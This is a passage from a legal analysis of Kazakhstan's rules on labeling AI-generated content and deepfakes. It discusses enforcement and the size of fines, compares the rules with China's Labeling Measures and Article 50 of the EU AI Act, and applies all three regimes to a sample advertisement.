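A brief search of Russian-language news found no fine or warning under Article 641-1 in 2026. The search didn't cover court records or Kazakh-language news, so it could easily have missed a small fine against a local firm. It also didn't cover deepfake prosecutions under other articles. In June, Khamidullina and Greshnikov still wrote about enforcement in the future tense. They also contrasted court practice on AI with the well-developed practice on personal data breaches, for which courts often hold companies liable. This suggests that lawyers had little court practice on AI to study five months after the law took effect.

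Prosecutors and police can use other provisions against people who make or spread deceptive deepfakes. Article 456-2 of the Code punishes the publication and distribution of false information by any method. The Institute of Parliamentarism worried that this article would overlap with the risk-management offence. If an AI system spread a false story, the authorities might not know whether to pursue the owner for poor risk management or the distributor for the story, and an owner might face both charges for the same event. The Institute proposed adding a note to Article 641-1 saying that Article 456-2 would apply whenever a user, operator or other person had initiated the publication.

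EY's summary contains no such note, but the limit to high-risk systems has removed much of the overlap. The man in the earlier example who posts a politician's cloned voice falls outside the disclosure offence if he made the recording through a website. He could still be liable for false information under Article 456-2. A label might help him there if it made the falsity obvious to everyone, so people who share deepfakes have a practical reason to keep the warning even though they face no penalty under Article 641-1.

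Lawmakers expected criminal law to deal with the worst cases. In the Senate debate of October 2025, the deputy Yekaterina Smyshlyaeva said that most countries punish wrongs committed with a deepfake, such as fraud or disinformation, rather than the making of the deepfake itself. She described a proposal in another bill to widen the fraud article of the Criminal Code. At the time, fraud was a more serious offence if it involved an "information system", a term she considered too narrow to cover many AI tools. The bill would have replaced that term with "object of informatization", the broader category to which the AI Law then assigned AI systems. She added that the drafters had gone no further and that deputies should develop something stricter.

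This approach makes sense for the fake video calls that worried Senator Serik Shaidarov, because a fraudster willing to risk a criminal conviction won't add a caption to avoid a fine of 64,875 tenge. It offers less to someone shown in a humiliating fake that causes no financial loss. The labeling rule and civil claims matter more in such cases.

### Whether the fines matter

Khamidullina and Greshnikov think the fines are not significant for medium-sized and large businesses. They expect attention from regulators, the public and the media to be a bigger problem than the fines, especially for banks, telecommunications operators and digital platforms.

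The fine of 432,500 tenge is small for a large company, which may spend more than that on legal advice about whether it needs a label. The total could grow if the authorities treated each unlabeled clip as a separate offence, because a popular app can produce thousands in a day. But EY's summary describes the offence as a failure to inform users about synthetic "results". The plural suggests that all the unlabeled clips from one faulty system count as one offence until the authorities have fined its owner and the failure happens again.

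Their point about reputation is sound for the companies they name, which could lose Kazakh customers to competitors. A bank would want to avoid headlines about an AI adviser that passed for a human. But reputation puts the most pressure on companies that had little reason to make deceptive deepfakes in the first place. The anonymous developer of a voice-cloning tool abroad has no reputation in Kazakhstan to protect. Even a bank suffers only if someone discovers the breach and makes it public, so the threat will stay weak as long as the authorities bring no cases that newspapers can report.

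## Comparison with China's labeling rules and Article 50 of the EU AI Act

China's labeling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, four and a half months before Kazakhstan's, and Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Both specify details that Article 21 of Kazakhstan's AI Law does not, such as who must label a clip that an AI company's customer posts online.

### China: labels from the generator to the platform

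The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and three other agencies published the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the "Measures") on 14 March 2025. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, explains how to apply the labels and took effect with the Measures on 1 September 2025, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025).

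The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes made with AI. Unlike Kazakhstan's definition of synthetic results, their definition doesn't require the content to imitate a person or an invented event. The English translation cited here uses "identifying" where most lawyers write "labeling", but it describes the same two kinds of label, explicit and implicit. An explicit label serves the same purpose as Kazakhstan's visible warning, but may appear either in the content or on the service's interface. An implicit label is a mark in the file's data.

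The Measures require AI services to add explicit labels only in the cases covered by Article 17 of the 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for generating or altering content with AI. That article covers chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, cloned voices, generated or swapped faces, and realistic virtual scenes, where the result could confuse or mislead the public. If a service lets people download its output, the downloaded file must carry the explicit label too, whereas the wording of Kazakhstan's law might allow unlabeled downloads.

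Implicit labels are required more widely. The service must record in the metadata that the content is AI-made, along with its own name or code and a reference number for the content. The Measures encourage but don't require watermarks. This keeps compliance costs low, but investigators can trace a file to the service that made it only while the metadata remain in the file.

Platforms partly make up for that weakness. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises their duties as verifying, disclosing and preserving labels. A platform must check the metadata of uploads and place a notice beside any content the metadata identify as AI-made. If the metadata do not identify it but the user declares it to be AI-made, the notice says that it may be. If there is neither identifying metadata nor a declaration, but the platform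 finds an explicit label or other traces of AI, the notice says that the content is suspected to be AI-made. A user who strips the metadata, declares nothing and leaves no label or other detectable trace can still avoid all three notices.

App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and, if so, check their labeling material. People who post AI-made content must declare it and use the platform's labeling function. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or give others tools to do so. A user can ask an AI service for a copy without the explicit label, but the user agreement must make that user responsible for labeling, and the service must keep records for at least six months.

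The Measures contain no general duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but explicit labels on a chatbot's screen largely serve that purpose. An annex to the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of GB 45438-2025, gives examples of labels for interactive screens. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI companions and similar services that imitate human personalities. The draft required providers to tell users clearly that they were dealing with an AI. It is unconfirmed whether a final version is in force.

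The Measures set no fines of their own and leave the authorities to punish breaches under other laws and regulations. One of these is the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China but not to organisations that develop or use such systems without offering them to the public. Where no other law sets a penalty, the interim measures allow officials to issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked, which gives it a practical way to act against companies with no local office or assets.

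### The EU: one duty for the maker, another for the user

Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name or trademark, whether it developed the system itself or had someone else do so. The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally. This distinction is clearer than the one Kazakhstan's law draws between owners and holders.

**Talking to an AI.** The European Commission's *Article 50*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design chatbots and other interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) includes bots on social networks, so the political bot that Kazakhstan's law probably does not cover would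 need an AI notice in the EU. People must receive the notice by the start of the first interaction. A sentence in rarely read terms of use does not meet the EU requirement, although it might satisfy Article 21 of Kazakhstan's law.

Article 50 requires providers to put machine-readable marks on all synthetic audio, images, video and text, and to make the content detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The European Commission treats marking and detection as separate requirements, so a watermark that nobody outside the company can check is not enough. It accepts metadata without a more robust technique only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output can't leave the car. A company that chose metadata as the safest option in Kazakhstan would usually have to add a more robust technique for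 the EU.

This duty does not apply to assistive tools for standard editing or to systems that don't substantially alter the deployer's input. The guidelines also exclude source code, single words, and messages that only machines read. Some internal company technical documents need no mark either.

**Visible labels.** Article 50 requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which the EU AI Act defines as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's guidelines interpret "existing" broadly. A realistic invented person counts because such a person could plausibly exist, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. It is unclear whether Kazakhstan's law covers invented faces. The guidelines also exclude minor edits, such as correcting colour or removing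 a passer-by from the background, whereas a retouched portrait arguably needs both labels in Kazakhstan.

A deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work still needs disclosure, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film might disclose a digitally recreated actor in an opening notice instead of a caption that stays on screen. The ordinary disclosure rule applies if the nature of the content is ambiguous or if it is both creative and informative.

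Deployers must also disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need not do so if someone has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least check the facts, not just the spelling. On a literal reading, Kazakhstan's law requires both labels on the AI-written short story. EU law requires no visible label on it, although the provider of the writing tool must still mark its output.

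Article 50 also requires deployers to tell people when they are exposed to systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits. It protects everyone who sees or hears the content, including people who never used the AI system, so it avoids the difficulty that the word "user" creates in Kazakhstan's law.

People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* applies this exclusion even to someone who makes deepfakes and shares them on social media, unless the activity regularly earns money or is otherwise professional. This is a large gap, since an amateur's deepfake can spread as widely as an advertiser's. The provider's machine-readable mark should still be in the file, but Article 50 does not require platforms that only host other people's content to look for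 it. The Commission strongly encourages these platforms to preserve marks and labels. The largest platforms must separately reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, and prominent labels on deceptive content are one possible way to do so.

### Guidelines, code and extra time in the EU

The Commission published its guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before Article 50 began to apply. It had then approved only a draft, which it planned to adopt formally once the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026). The web page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), last updated on 5 November, now lists them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

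The code of practice is a separate, voluntary document. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). It generally asks providers to combine several layers of machine-readable marking (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance (Reed Smith, *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*). Google has joined it (Kazpravda.kz, 2026).

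A company that signs the code can expect fewer requests for information, but signing doesn't prove that it obeys the law. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity. Companies that don't sign can comply by other means.

The same regulation gave generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. This extension did not cover chatbot notices or deepfake labels. Content generated before 2 August needs no label, except for public-interest texts published after that date. Kazakhstan's law has no comparable transition. Its Article 21 regulates distribution, so read literally, it covers an old deepfake that someone shares today.

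National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement of Article 50, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Kazakhstan's highest fine is worth about €1,600.

### The three regimes compared

| Point | China | EU | Kazakhstan |
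|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | AI-made text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Synthetic text, images, audio and video for marks; deepfakes and some texts for visible labels | Content that imitates a person or events that never happened |
| Interaction notice | Screen labels for some services; companion rules drafted in 2025 | Required unless obvious | No express rule, only notice of AI in goods, works and services |
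| Machine-readable mark | Metadata required, watermarks encouraged | Required, with a means of detection | Required, technique unspecified |
| Visible label | Listed services whose output could confuse the public | Deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest texts | All synthetic results in distribution |
| Who is bound | AI services, platforms, app stores and people who post | Providers and deployers | Owners and holders; the distribution rule names nobody |
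| Exceptions | Copies without explicit labels on request; systems not offered to the public | Obvious AI, assistive editing, reviewed text, personal use; lighter rule for art and satire | None in Article 21 |
| Technical standard | Mandatory GB 45438-2025 | Voluntary code of practice | Ministry procedure, adoption unconfirmed |
| Foreign companies | Those serving the public in mainland China | Those on the EU market or whose output is used in the EU | Those active "in the territory" of Kazakhstan, which they may dispute |
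| Penalties | Set by other laws; suspension possible | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Up to 865,000 tenge |

Kazakhstan's labeling rules are closest to China's in their basic design. Both countries require a visible and a machine-readable label on the same deepfake and make whoever runs the AI system primarily responsible for them, while the EU divides responsibility for the two labels between provider and deployer. Neither China's Measures nor Article 21 has a lighter rule for art or satire. Both countries also have a state body set the labels' technical form, but China published its standard six months before companies had to use it.

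Kazakhstan's law is closer to the EU's than to China's in the content it covers. Kazakhstan's definition of synthetic results and the EU's definition of deepfakes both require imitation, although the EU's includes objects and places, and Kazakhstan's includes text. Kazakhstan also applies this narrow definition to the machine-readable mark, so its marking duty covers less content than China's or the EU's. Its visible label duty is stricter in one respect, because it applies even to content that could not mislead anyone, while China and the EU require visible labels on images and video only when they could mislead people. Deputies created this difference when they removed the words "may mislead" from the draft.

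Like Article 50, Kazakhstan's law does not prescribe a marking technique, but it lacks the EU's quality tests and its duty to provide detection. Neither law gives platforms or app stores labeling duties. Kazakhstan's territorial approach to foreign companies is closer to China's focus on services offered inside the country than to the EU's focus on where people use the output. Kazakhstan and the EU both set specific fines, but the amounts are very different. Neither China nor the EU has a close match for Kazakhstan's notice about goods, works and services.

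These similarities don't show that Kazakhstan's drafters copied the EU or Chinese rules. They had time to do so, since the EU Act dates from 2024 and China released a draft of its Measures in September 2024, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025). But a visible warning and a machine-readable mark are the obvious tools for labeling AI-generated content, so legislators could easily have chosen both independently.

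### One advertisement under three laws

An advertising agency uses an American company's online video model to generate a clip in which a presenter who doesn't exist tries a face cream and praises it. The agency downloads the clip and posts it on a social network.

**In China**, the American company must add both labels if it offers the model to the public there, because the model generates a realistic face that could mislead viewers. The agency may ask for a copy without the explicit label, but must then label the clip itself. Either way, it must declare the clip AI-made when posting it. The social network must check the metadata and add its own notice. If the American company doesn't serve the Chinese public and the agency got access some other way, the company is probably outside the Measures, but the agency and the network still have their duties.

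**In the EU**, the American company is the provider and must mark the clip in machine-readable form. The agency is the deployer and must tell viewers that the presenter is AI-generated. It can't rely on the hidden mark to do this. It would also struggle to claim the lighter rule for creative works, because the European Commission rejects it for a realistic synthetic influencer who simply demonstrates a sponsored product. The agency may use the social network's labeling tool if the label is clear enough. The cream's manufacturer is not a deployer if it only commissioned the advertisement and left decisions about AI to the agency. Moving the agency outside the EU would change little if it aimed the clip at European viewers.

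**In Kazakhstan**, the clip probably needs both labels. Even if "an individual" means only a real person, the clip still shows a product trial that never happened. As with the politician's voice cloned through a website, the tool's owner, here the American company, is responsible for informing users, and the agency would probably not be fined for posting the clip unlabeled. The social network must label the clip as advertising, but it has no duty to tell viewers that the woman recommending the cream isn't real.
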